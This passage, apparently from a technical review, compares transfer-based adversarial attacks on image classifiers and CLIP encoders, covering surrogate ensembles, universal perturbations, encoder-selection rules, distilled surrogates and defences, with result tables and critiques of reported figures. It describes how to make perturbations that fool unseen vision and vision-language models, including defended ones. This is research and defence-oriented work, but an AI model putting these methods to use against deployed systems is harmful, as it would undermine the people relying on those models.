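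Unlike in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, better ways of combining the surrogates made a big difference here. SVRE fooled the four transformers on 98.0% of images, 24 points more than the plain average. The plain average fooled the models in this ensemble unevenly, succeeding on nearly all images for Visformer but on fewer than 80% for ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B. It also hadn't reached its full strength after ten steps. Tripling the step size, without extra computation, raised the average success rate over several base attacks from 70.5% to 87.1% on transformers and from 48.1% to 65.5% on convolutional networks. Part of SVRE's advantage also comes from extra computation, since it took almost nine times as long as the plain average.

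The method also reweights the surrogates at each step, so that a network with half the largest loss gets four times the weight of the network with the largest loss. On its own, this rule added 8.1 points on transformers and 4.5 on convolutional networks. Combined with varied surrogates and larger steps, it added only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Dominance was a problem for the weak attack, but those two changes removed most of it.

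Two columns of results are too doubtful to use. The adversarially trained ViT had an error rate between 97.4% and 98.0% under every attack, including ones that fooled ordinary transformers on about 60% of images. This suggests a fault in the test rather than a real weakness to every attack. The figures for MobileViTv2, a hybrid, equal the average of the seven columns beside them in all twenty rows, so they are probably a mislabelled average.

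### Universal perturbations between the two kinds of network

All these results concern perturbations made for one image at a time. Few studies have directly measured how UAPs transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. The clearest measurements come from *FG-UAP* (2022), which computed UAPs on single networks and tested them on others, including three sizes of DeiT. The table shows fooling ratios in percent.

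| UAP from | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.9 | 48.8 | 39.5 | 29.9 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 73.1 | 59.6 | 49.0 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 14.8 |
| VGG-16 | 93.5 | 56.7 | 45.8 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

A UAP made on any of the three convolutional networks changed DeiT-B's prediction on only about one image in seven. The smallest DeiT was roughly twice as easy to fool as the largest. The two differ mainly in width, so size appears to matter more here than in Hwang and colleagues' clusters. UAPs made on transformers transferred well to convolutional networks, especially AlexNet and the VGGs, so the asymmetry is the same as for image-specific perturbations.

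More surprisingly, UAPs from one transformer also transferred poorly to another. The highest fooling ratio on any held-out transformer was 36.8%, even between similar designs. If this holds generally, adding transformers to the surrogates may strengthen a UAP against transformers less than it strengthened NAMEA.

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also measures transfer between convolutional networks and a ViT. It scores UAPs by how reliably they keep working when the perturbed image undergoes small random rotations, shifts and similar changes. Scores for transfer to or from the ViT were lower than those between convolutional networks, but never below 32%. This score differs from a fooling ratio, so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly. Both papers test UAPs made on single networks, so neither shows how much a convolutional or mixed ensemble would improve a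 UAP against a transformer.

### Defended targets

Wang, Ge and colleagues included five defences in their benchmark. Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. The other three clean the image before it is classified. HGD uses a network trained to restore the classifier's internal features, NRP uses a self-supervised purifier, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

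| Defence | ResNet-50 alone | Plain average of four | MBA | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.6 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 70.8 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 63.0 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 | 85.7 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 93.8 | 82.3 | 86.4 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 75.3 |

The figures for adversarial training and randomised smoothing make the attacks look stronger than they are, because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including on images that a defended network would misclassify without any perturbation. The basic iterated attack on ResNet-50 fooled ViT on only 7.5% of images, yet it scored 39.7% against adversarial training and 26.2% against smoothing. Most of those errors were probably not caused by the attack. The four-network ensemble raised these two rates by only 3.7 and 5.2 points, respectively.

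Targeted attacks avoid this problem, because a network rarely predicts the attacker's chosen class by accident. With 300 steps, the plain average of four moved at most 0.1% of images into the chosen class on any defended target, and fewer than 1% on any transformer. MBA reached 14.8% on ViT, 68.5% on Visformer and 56.8% on HGD, but at most 0.3% on the other four defences. The targeted results for SVRE and AdaEA are too poor to be informative. SVRE moved only 9.2% of images into the chosen class on ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, which suggests that its settings were unsuitable.

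The ensemble's success rate was 45 points higher than that of ResNet-50 alone against HGD, and 35 points higher against NRP. This does not show that NRP is weak in general, because it was one of the two strongest of nine defences in the non-attention paper, which used half the budget and mixed surrogates. Even NAMEA succeeded against it on only 31.6% of images there. The two tests may also have used different classifiers behind NRP.

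DRA fine-tunes a single surrogate, rather than using an ensemble, so that its gradients point towards or away from what real images of a class look like. It was the strongest attack in the table on every defence except NRP, and the only one that made much progress against adversarial training, smoothing or DiffPure. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories, since they can be combined. Still, DRA beat the plain ensemble by 54 points on smoothing, which suggests that the kind of gradient a surrogate provides can matter more against defences than the number of surrogates.

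### Democratic Training

Defences designed for UAPs can exploit the fact that the pattern is the same on every image. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for traces of such patterns inside the network. They applied a softmax to the activations of a layer's units, so that the results p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one, and calculated the entropy:

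H = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

Entropy is high when many units share the activity and low when a few account for most of it. Four equally active units have an entropy of 1.39. If one unit has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17.

They measured entropy on clean photographs, on the same photographs with a targeted UAP added, and on the UAP alone. In the early layers, clean and perturbed photographs had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the perturbed photographs had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the UAP alone. This fits Zhang, Benz and colleagues' finding that a UAP contains features of its own. A few strong features from the UAP seem to dominate the network's decision, somewhat as one surrogate can dominate an ensemble.

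Democratic Training fine-tunes the network to resist such takeovers. For each batch of clean images, it takes small steps that lower the entropy of a late layer while keeping the changes to the pixels within a budget. It then updates the network's weights to reduce a mixture of two losses:

loss = α · (cross-entropy on low-entropy images) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy on clean images)

Both parts use the correct labels, so the network learns to give the right answer even when a few features are unusually strong. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances resistance to UAPs against accuracy on clean images. The method doesn't compute any UAPs or require the attacker's target class. It uses at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average.

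Sun and colleagues tested the fine-tuning defense on seven convolutional networks and five datasets, with eight target classes for each network. The share of images that the UAPs moved into the chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. The defense also worked against four other ways of making UAPs, including a visible patch covering 2% of the image, with average targeted success between 0.9% and 2.9% after fine-tuning.

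The next table compares it with other defences. All figures are averages in percent, except the last column, which is in percentage points. The figures for Democratic Training cover all seven networks.

| Defence | Accuracy with UAP | Targeted success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 69.3 | 2.8 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning on targeted image-specific attacks | 46.4 | 16.7 | −10.4 |
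| Fine-tuning on ten known UAPs | 47.6 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 46.8 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 2.2 | −11.0 |
| DensePure | 80.2 | 1.0 | −12.1 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and DensePure uses a diffusion model to clean several copies of each image, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. Both kept more accuracy under attack than Democratic Training, but they lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 to 12 points. Selective feature regeneration, which adds new layers to repair damaged features, kept images out of the attacker's chosen class as well as Democratic Training did, but left many more images misclassified.

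Democratic Training shows the same difference between blocking the chosen class and keeping the right answer. On VGG-19, it cut targeted success from 70.1% to 7.7%, but the network still classified only 43.1% of perturbed images correctly, compared with about 66% of clean ones. Many of the remaining errors would count as successes for an untargeted UAP.

These tests used UAPs computed on the original network, before fine-tuning. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned network could compute a new UAP on it, which is a harder test. An ensemble attacker without that access would have to rely on transfer, and the main experiments do not include UAPs from other networks.

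## Choosing surrogates from a large pool of image encoders

Most of the ensembles described so far had three or four members, usually trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Public software libraries also offer dozens of CLIP image encoders, which differ widely in design, size and training data. Researchers can use such a pool to test how large and varied an ensemble should be, and how much the choice of members at each step of the attack matters.

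OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in 2021. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and both kinds of embedding lie in the same space, so an image has a measurable similarity to a sentence. Each training step uses b images with their captions. If s(j, k) is the similarity between image j and caption k, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the loss is:

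loss = −(1/2b) · Σⱼ [ log( e^(s(j,j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(j,k)/τ) ) + log( e^(s(j,j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(k,j)/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm rewards picking the right caption for image j, and the second rewards picking the right image for caption j. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. With τ = 0.01 and only two captions, the one whose similarity is higher by 0.04 gets a probability of 98%.

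A CLIP model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds a sentence such as "an image of a cat" for each class and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the image's. Search engines can use the same embeddings to match photographs with text, and many vision-language models pass a CLIP encoder's output to a language model. A UAP that shifts the image embedding could therefore disrupt all these tasks.

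### An objective without labels

The attack in *X-Transfer Attacks* looks for the pattern v that moves image embeddings as far as possible from where they were. It minimises the following quantity, averaged over many images x and over the chosen encoders f:

sim( f(x + v), f(x) )

The untargeted attack needs no labels or captions, so it works with any image encoder. It averages the encoders' losses rather than their embeddings, because embeddings with different numbers of dimensions can't be meaningfully averaged. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so an encoder can't dominate just by producing large numbers, as VGG-16 did with its logits in Weng and colleagues' ensemble. An encoder could still dominate if its output changes more than the others' when the pixels change. For a targeted UAP, the attack instead raises the similarity between the perturbed image and a sentence the attacker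 chooses.

### Choosing encoders during the attack

The researchers built pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. At each step, the attack uses a quarter of the pool (4, 8 or 16 encoders), takes a small step along the sign of the averaged gradient, and clips the perturbation to a limit of 12/255. It makes one pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images, which takes about 1,250 steps.

The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Before each step, every encoder i gets a score, and the attack uses those with the highest scores:

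score = Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

Rᵢ is a running average of the encoder's loss, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used it, and n is the total for all encoders. The loss is high when the pattern has hardly moved the embedding, so the first term favours encoders that are hard to fool, much like min-max weights. (As published, the reward for targeted attacks has the wrong sign, because a high similarity then means success. The code presumably reverses it.)

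The second term favors encoders that have rarely been selected. A full run with the pool of 16 makes about 5,000 selections. By then, an encoder used 300 times gets a bonus of 0.24 and one used 100 times gets 0.41. That difference is large for a loss that cannot exceed 1, so no encoder goes unselected for long.

### Results across datasets, models and tasks

The nine target CLIP encoders (two ResNets and seven vision transformers) were not in any pool. The success rate here is the relative fall in a model's score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The last row of the table averages 16 results for captioning and question answering on four open vision-language models (OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2). All figures except those in the first row are percentages.

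| | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders used at each step | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Zero-shot classification, eight datasets | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet alone | 31.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Finding the text for an image | 42.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Finding the image for a text | 34.5 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| Vision-language models | 20.1 | 29.4 | 35.8 | 38.1 |

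The images used to compute the pattern mattered less than the encoders. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, lowered the average for the pool of 16 from 69.2% to 65.4%.

The best earlier UAP designed for CLIP averaged 51.6% on the eight classification datasets. An ensemble of the three ImageNet classifiers that Weng and colleagues used (DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) reached 50.8%, slightly more than X-Transfer with one CLIP encoder. The researchers took these earlier UAPs from the original repositories or generated them with the original code. If the classifier UAPs used the usual budget of 10/255, part of X-Transfer's advantage comes from its larger budget.

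Targeted UAPs also transferred well between encoders. On average over ten target sentences, they made encoders match 50.1% of ImageNet images to the target sentence with the pool of 16 and 57.2% with the pool of 64. Transfer to vision-language models was generally weaker, and a larger pool did not always help. On VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, the pool of 32 beat the pool of 64 on all four models.

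Adversarial training gave strong protection. Two CLIP encoders fine-tuned on perturbations of only 2/255 lost 13.4% and 6.6% of their accuracy to X-Transfer's patterns.

### More surrogates or better selection

Most of the gain from using a pool of 16 encoders instead of one doesn't depend on the selection rule. Choosing encoders at random gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit rule and 69.0% for a simpler rule that used the same reward. Access to the pool added 18.5 points, and the bandit rule added another 2.3. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the reward is "the primary driver behind X-Transfer's success".

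They also compared X-Transfer with a fixed ensemble that used all its encoders at every step. The fixed ensemble improved as they added encoders in a balanced order, and it was best with all 16. X-Transfer did about as well using only one encoder per step, as long as it could change encoders between steps. Computing time ranged from 0.3 GPU-days with one encoder per step to 8.0 with all 16.

A bigger pool does not help with every objective. When the researchers combined their selection method with the loss from ETU, an earlier attack designed for CLIP, the attack scored 48.2% with the pool of 16 encoders, while ETU alone reached 49.8% with a single encoder. That encoder was also one of the nine targets, which may have raised ETU's average a little but cannot explain why 15 more encoders brought no gain.

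The pools differ in composition as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. ResNets make up 4 of the 16 encoders in the smallest pool but only 3 of the 64 in the largest, while most of the targets are transformers. The largest pool also contains close relatives of some targets, such as an enlarged version of the target EVA02-E/14 trained on the same data, LAION-2B. Other additions bring little variety. Three pairs in the pool of 32 appear to be the same network saved one training epoch apart.

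A better selection rule might still help more than these results suggest. Mamede and colleagues studied deepfake detectors and found that image-specific perturbations from the other detectors fooled a target on average 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. When they picked the most successful surrogate and attack for each image afterwards, the rate rose to 64.5%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. This rate is an upper limit because an attacker would have to know in advance which surrogate and attack would work on each image. The limit would be lower for a UAP, which cannot use a different surrogate for each image.

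### Architecture and training data

In X-Transfer's tests with single encoders, perturbations made with ResNets transferred poorly to transformers, while those made with transformers did transfer to ResNets. This resembles the asymmetry between ImageNet classifiers, but here the two kinds of encoder also had very different training data. The ResNets in the pools were trained on about 12 or 15 million image-text pairs, and most of the other encoders on 400 million to several billion.

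The rival attacks allow a cleaner comparison of architectures because OpenAI trained their encoders on the same dataset. C-PGC, another attack designed for CLIP, averaged about 24% with a ResNet-101 and 50% to 52% with a ViT-B/16. ETU scored 25.2% with a ResNet and 49.8% with the ViT. Architecture therefore made a difference of about 25 points with the training data held fixed, though the gap would probably have been smaller with fewer transformers among the targets.

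Training data can matter about as much as architecture. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) computed universal patches for infrared images, each on a single encoder. Patches from OpenAI's CLIP had an average success rate of 31% to 51%, depending on the dataset, while patches from Meta's version of CLIP averaged 13% to 28%, even though both encoders use the ViT-L/14 architecture. The comparison includes only one encoder from each company, so other differences in training could also be responsible.

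The training task may matter more than either. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found good transfer between different architectures trained as ordinary classifiers, but poor transfer between a ResNet-50 trained this way and one trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that, among encoders with identical architectures, image-text training produced much better surrogates than classification training. However, its targets were built on CLIP, so part of the advantage could come from an origin shared by the surrogates and targets. The three ImageNet classifiers that matched a single CLIP encoder in X-Transfer's tests are evidence that a UAP can transfer between models trained on different tasks.

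These results don't show whether architecture or training data matters more in general, because X-Transfer's pools vary both at once and the tests that hold one fixed use different attacks and targets. The bandit rule most often chose large transformers trained on a variety of datasets. The researchers took this as a sign that varied data help, but the rule favours encoders that are hard to fool, and those are not necessarily the best surrogates. The encoders it often chose included two ViT-H/14s, one trained on Meta's data and the other on a different large collection, but Meta's data produced the weaker surrogate in the infrared tests.

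### The selective ensemble attack

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* applies the same idea to image-specific perturbations, but with a simpler selection rule. At each step, its selective ensemble attack picks m networks at random from a pool of s, averages their logits, and takes a sign step with momentum. The computation per step depends on m, while the variety of networks used over the whole attack depends mostly on s. With a pool of 20 networks and four drawn at each of ten steps, the attack is expected to use 20 · (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 18, different networks.

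The researchers used 20 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 1,000 images that every network classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the average percentage success rates of the attack with momentum.

| Surrogates | Two convolutional networks | Two transformers | Four defences | All eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 90.5 | 53.4 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
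| A random 4 of 20 | 97.6 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| All 20 at every step | 99.1 | 86.5 | 93.6 | 93.2 |

Across eight base attacks, the four fixed surrogates averaged 82.4%, the four randomly selected ones 90.9%, and all 20 together 95.2%. Random selection therefore achieved two thirds of the full ensemble's gain over the fixed four with about a fifth of the computation.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of using more surrogates in each step from the effect of changing them between steps. Attacks that used the same three surrogates at every step succeeded on 30.8% of images against four defended networks. Drawing three at each step from a pool of four raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step raised it only to 35.2%. This agrees with X-Transfer's result for one encoder per step.

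More elaborate ways of combining four fixed surrogates helped less than choosing from 20. With momentum, SVRE reached 79.8% in 37 minutes on the 1,000 images, and SMER reached 80.4% in 93 minutes. The selective attack reached 88.4% in six minutes. It kept all 20 networks in memory, which used about a fifth of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, not counting gradients. Loading only the chosen networks at each step would have added about two minutes.

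Learned selection didn't help here. With two networks per step, an optimised rule scored 83.0%, compared with 83.5% for independent random draws and 85.5% for random draws that never repeated a network. Ten steps may be too few to learn which networks are useful, whereas X-Transfer's rule has more than a thousand steps. Avoiding repeats guarantees that a short attack uses the whole pool.

#### Variety with the number held fixed

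The selective attack paper also reports a test of variety with the number of surrogates fixed at four. Attacks using four networks from a single family succeeded on 65.6% of images for VGG, 73.0% for dual-path networks (DPN, which combine features of ResNet and DenseNet), 73.3% for ResNet and 76.5% for DenseNet. Using one network from each family raised the success rate to 78.5%, which is 6.4 percentage points above the single-family average but only 2.0 above DenseNet, the best single family.

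The kind of network mattered more when a fourth surrogate was added to ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11. The first row below shows the success rate, in percent, of the fixed ensemble of those three, and the other rows show the rates for the selective attack with one more network in the pool.

| Added network | MobileNetV2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 94.7 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
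| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B | 97.1 | 95.9 | 84.4 | 77.9 |
| CaiT-S | 96.8 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 84.0 |

The last four rows all use the same number of surrogates, so the differences between them come from the added network. Against DeiT-B, adding a ViT-B improved the attack by 21 points more than adding a ResNet-50 did, and adding CaiT-S, a deeper transformer closely related to DeiT, improved it by 30 points more. Against DPN-131, a convolutional network, adding a transformer instead of another convolutional network weakened the attack by less than two points. These perturbations were image-specific and had a large budget. A UAP might have to be weakened more against one kind of network to become stronger against the other.

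### Where the gains level off

There are theoretical reasons to expect better transfer from more surrogates, but attackers also need to know when another one is no longer worth adding. The selective attack improved steadily as its pool grew from 4 to 20 networks, then more slowly up to 40, by which point it had little room left to improve. Liu and colleagues found the same ceiling effect in their work on scaling laws. Untargeted attacks at ordinary perturbation budgets quickly approached 100% success, and they saw a steady gain with each doubling of the ensemble only after reducing the budget to 2/255.

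Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. In Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks, larger ensembles raised success by more than 20 points against adversarially trained networks, more than 30 against DiffPure and more than 70 against HGD. In the 2026 benchmark, a plain average of four networks had almost no targeted success against defences. Liu and colleagues used a stronger attack as well as more surrogates, so ensemble size alone doesn't explain the difference. They also found that gains continued with up to 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates.

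Larger ensembles can also help when the attacker receives feedback from the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) adjusts each surrogate's weight in the ensemble based on the target's outputs. In its tests of targeted attacks, success rose as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 networks.

X-Transfer provides the most direct evidence for UAPs. Its average over eight datasets understates the gains from using more than 16 encoders, because three of the datasets were already close to their limit with 16. One of these, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, so a model that guesses at random is still right 10% of the time. If the model's clean accuracy was 90%, the largest possible relative drop was about 89%, and the attack with 16 encoders already caused a drop of 86.6%.

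On the other five datasets, the average rose from 30.8% with one encoder to 56.1% with a pool of 16, 63.2% with 32 and 66.0% with 64. It gained about 6.3 points per doubling up to 16, 7.1 from 16 to 32 and 2.8 from 32 to 64, so growth slowed while the average was still well below the maximum. The later additions may have been too similar to encoders already in the pool, or the perturbation budget may have been too small for a single pattern to exploit more of the encoders' weaknesses.

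In two further experiments, success kept rising as the pool grew. It rose from 74.0% to 82.9% and then 89.7% with a penalty on the total size of the pattern instead of a fixed limit per pixel, and from 49.9% to 55.9% and then 96.0% with a visible patch. However, the researchers also weakened the penalty on size each time they enlarged the pool, so the patterns could grow too. Repeating these tests with patterns of equal size, and with pools that keep the same mix of architectures and training data, would show how much the extra encoders contributed.

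## Replacing the ensemble with a single model

Every surrogate in an ensemble adds a gradient calculation to each step of the attack. Two methods are designed to get the benefit of several networks from a single one. Common knowledge learning trains a new surrogate to imitate networks with different architectures, while UnivIntruder uses one CLIP model trained on a very wide range of images.

### Training one student on several teachers

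Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities for a photograph, such as 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.001 for truck, contain information about which classes look alike that the label "cat" does not. Engineers mostly use distillation to make a small network nearly as accurate as a large one. *Common knowledge learning for generating transferable adversarial examples* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used it to make a better surrogate for image-specific attacks.

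They began with what they call output inconsistency, meaning that networks that agree on an image's class can still give it very different probabilities. They measured it by averaging the KL divergence between two networks' outputs over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Perturbations tended to transfer less well between networks with a higher divergence, and the divergence was usually higher between a convolutional network and a transformer than between two convolutional networks.

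Yang and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency causes poor transfer, but the KL divergence used to measure it also depends on how confident each network is. Doubling all of a network's logits changes its divergence from other networks but not the classes it predicts, so the same perturbations still fool it. The inconsistency is therefore better read as a sign of other differences between the networks.

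The student's training loss has two parts. The first compares its probability for each class k, Sₖ, with the probability Tⱼₖ from each teacher j:

output loss = Σⱼ Σₖ Sₖ · log( Sₖ / Tⱼₖ )

Averaging the teachers' logits gives the output that minimises this sum. A student that matched this output on every possible image would be no better as a surrogate than the equal-weight ensemble, so any advantage must come from how the student differs from the ensemble.

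The second part trains the student's input gradient to match a combined gradient d from the teachers:

gradient loss = ‖ ∇ₓ L_S − d ‖²

L_S is the student's classification loss. Two teachers' gradients conflict if their dot product is negative. Before adding up the gradients to get d, the method removes from each gradient in a conflicting pair the component that points along the other. *Bag of Tricks* does much the same, but during the attack rather than during training.

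Suppose two teachers have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), and a small step in that direction lowers the second teacher's loss. The projection changes the gradients to (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), and a small step along their sum, (1.5, 2.5), raises both losses. The method doesn't rescale the gradients to equal length, so a teacher with large gradients could still dominate d.

The projection made little difference. With a ResNet-18 student, matching the outputs alone gave success rates of 86.9% on VGG-16, 78.9% on Swin-T and 59.9% on ViT-S. Also matching the plain sum of the gradients added 0.8 to 2.5 points, and using the projection to remove conflicts added at most 0.7 more. In their 2023 preprint, Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried using the largest teacher gradient at each pixel value, which gave results within 0.3 points of the projection's.

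### The student against its teachers

The four teachers were ResNet-50, Inception v3, Swin-T and MLP-Mixer. The table shows success rates in percent on four CIFAR-10 networks that were not teachers. The attacks used 30 steps with momentum and a budget of 8/255. ConvMixer is a convolutional network that takes image patches as input.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ConvMixer | ViT-S | Mean |
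|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 58.2 | 37.2 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50 teacher alone | 72.8 | 78.4 | 61.8 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| Swin-T teacher alone | 23.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 | 38.4 | 30.7 |
| Plain ensemble of the four teachers | 82.7 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 59.8 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-18 student | 87.7 | 88.4 | 81.7 | 62.1 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-50 student | 86.9 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| Swin-T student | 37.3 | 27.6 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

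These rates include images that the targets misclassify even without a perturbation, which make up 5% to 9% of images for the three convolutional targets and 21% for ViT-S. Even so, the ResNet-18 student did 19 points better than an ordinary ResNet-18 and 17 points better than the ResNet-50 teacher.

Yang and colleagues' method has a less secure lead over the ensemble, at only four points. They write that it beats the ensemble on unseen networks, but the ensemble did six points better on ConvMixer. The ensemble was also weak. It fooled three of its members on 98% to 100% of images but ResNet-50 on only 84%, and it fooled DenseNet-121 less often than a perturbation made with ResNet-50 alone. This looks like the uneven influence that Weng and colleagues found in their UAP ensemble. A balanced ensemble might have closed the gap, but the comparison includes only the plain average.

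A cleaner test used 1,000 images that the target networks had all classified correctly before the attack. The images came from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With ResNet-50 and ViT-S as teachers, distillation raised the average success rate of attacks made with ResNet-18 from 27.7% to 57.6% on three held-out networks, though none of the three was a transformer. Targeted attacks stayed weak, with their success rate rising from 3.4% to 6.4%.

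The student's architecture still mattered a great deal. The Swin-T student learned from the same teachers as the ResNet-18 student but averaged 35 points lower, and it was the weaker surrogate even against ViT-S, which is also a transformer.

The choice of teachers mattered too. Attacks made with a ResNet-18 student fooled DenseNet-121, which was never a teacher, on 81.9% of images when the student had learned from four convolutional networks, 82.8% when it had learned from four networks that Yang and colleagues class as non-convolutional, and 88.4% when it had learned from two of each. Mixing the two types therefore helped even though the number of teachers stayed the same and the target was convolutional. Different architectures are still needed with distillation, but for training the student rather than for making the attack.

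### What a student costs

The trained ResNet-18 student attacked 10,000 images in 41 seconds, compared with 1,175 seconds for the ensemble. These times exclude training, which Yang and colleagues estimate takes about five times as much computation as training one ordinary network. Training makes up to 600 passes through 50,000 images, so it computes each teacher's gradient up to 30 million times. A 30-step ensemble attack computes each gradient 30 times per image. Unless someone else has already trained the student, it therefore saves computation only after attacking about a million images.

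The saving would be even smaller for a UAP, because the attacker computes the pattern only once. A run of *X-Transfer Attacks* makes just one pass through about 1.3 million images. To be worth training, a student would have to produce a UAP that transfers better, but Yang and colleagues tested only image-specific perturbations. They also didn't compare their method with changing surrogates between steps. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* got most of the benefit of a large ensemble that way, without any training.

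A smaller study found a similar speed-up but no better transfer. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained two ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 as teachers, and used them to attack GoogLeNet. One student switched teachers every four epochs and the other learned from both at once. The students' multi-step attacks succeeded on 95% and 93% of images, compared with 96% for the ensemble and 93% for ResNet-50 alone, and ran six times as fast as the ensemble. With a single step, the students reached 86% and 83%, and the ensemble 77%.

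The experiment has no ordinary ResNet-18 as a control, so the single-step advantage could come from the student's small architecture rather than its teachers. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 grey levels, which limits how much the multi-step attacks could differ. Pradhan and colleagues reported the students that transferred best out of several settings, which favours their method. One of those settings, softening the teachers' probabilities, often helps ordinary distillation but here lowered multi-step success in every comparison, by up to ten points.

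### One broadly trained surrogate

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnivIntruder, which computes targeted UAPs on a single CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The attacker needs the names of the target network's classes and a public image dataset, but not the target's training data.

For each image, the attack measures how the pattern changes CLIP's image embedding. It compares that change with the difference between two text embeddings, one for the chosen class and one for the image's own class. Call their cosine similarity s_t, and let sₙ be the same quantity for each other class n. The pattern minimises:

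loss = −log( e^(s_t) / ( e^(s_t) + Σₙ e^(sₙ) ) )

The attack uses changes in the embedding, which cancels features that the public images happen to share, such as a blue tint. It also rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the images at random, so the pattern can't depend on exact pixel positions.

A broadly trained model such as CLIP might replace an ensemble of narrower ones because it has to represent almost anything that people write captions about. An ImageNet classifier needs only features that separate its 1,000 classes, and CLIP has probably learned many of these. If a pattern moves CLIP's embedding towards "hen" by adding features that hens really have, other networks that recognise hens should respond to it too, but they should not respond if the pattern exploits a quirk of CLIP.

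An ablation suggests that the attack exploits quirks of the single model by default. Without the random transformations, success on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 2.4%, and on vision transformers from 63.5% to 6.5%. The attack therefore benefited from the model's broad training only when it also varied the images. Leaving out the names of the other classes cut success to between 14% and 25%.

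### The comparison with narrow surrogates

Xu and colleagues tested 23 ImageNet classifiers with "hen" as the chosen class. The table shows the percentage of images that UnivIntruder and two other attacks, CleanSheet and CGNC, moved into that class. CleanSheet computes a UAP on an ensemble of light convolutional networks trained on the target's dataset. CGNC trains a generator, here with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate, to make a different perturbation for each image.

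| Target family | UnivIntruder (one CLIP) | CleanSheet (ensemble) | CGNC (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2 | 63.0 | 80.9 |
| VGG | 65.8 | 66.8 | 80.8 |
| MobileNet | 85.1 | 65.2 | 85.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| DenseNet | 80.1 | 70.4 | 88.4 |
| ViT | 63.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| Swin | 40.8 | 27.6 | 49.1 |
| Mean, budget 32/255 | 69.7 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Mean, budget 16/255 | 30.4 | 10.7 | 28.5 |

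The main results use a budget of 32/255, about three times the usual limit for UAPs, and volunteers could see most of the patterns at that strength. Halving the budget more than halved UnivIntruder's success, but it still outperformed CleanSheet.

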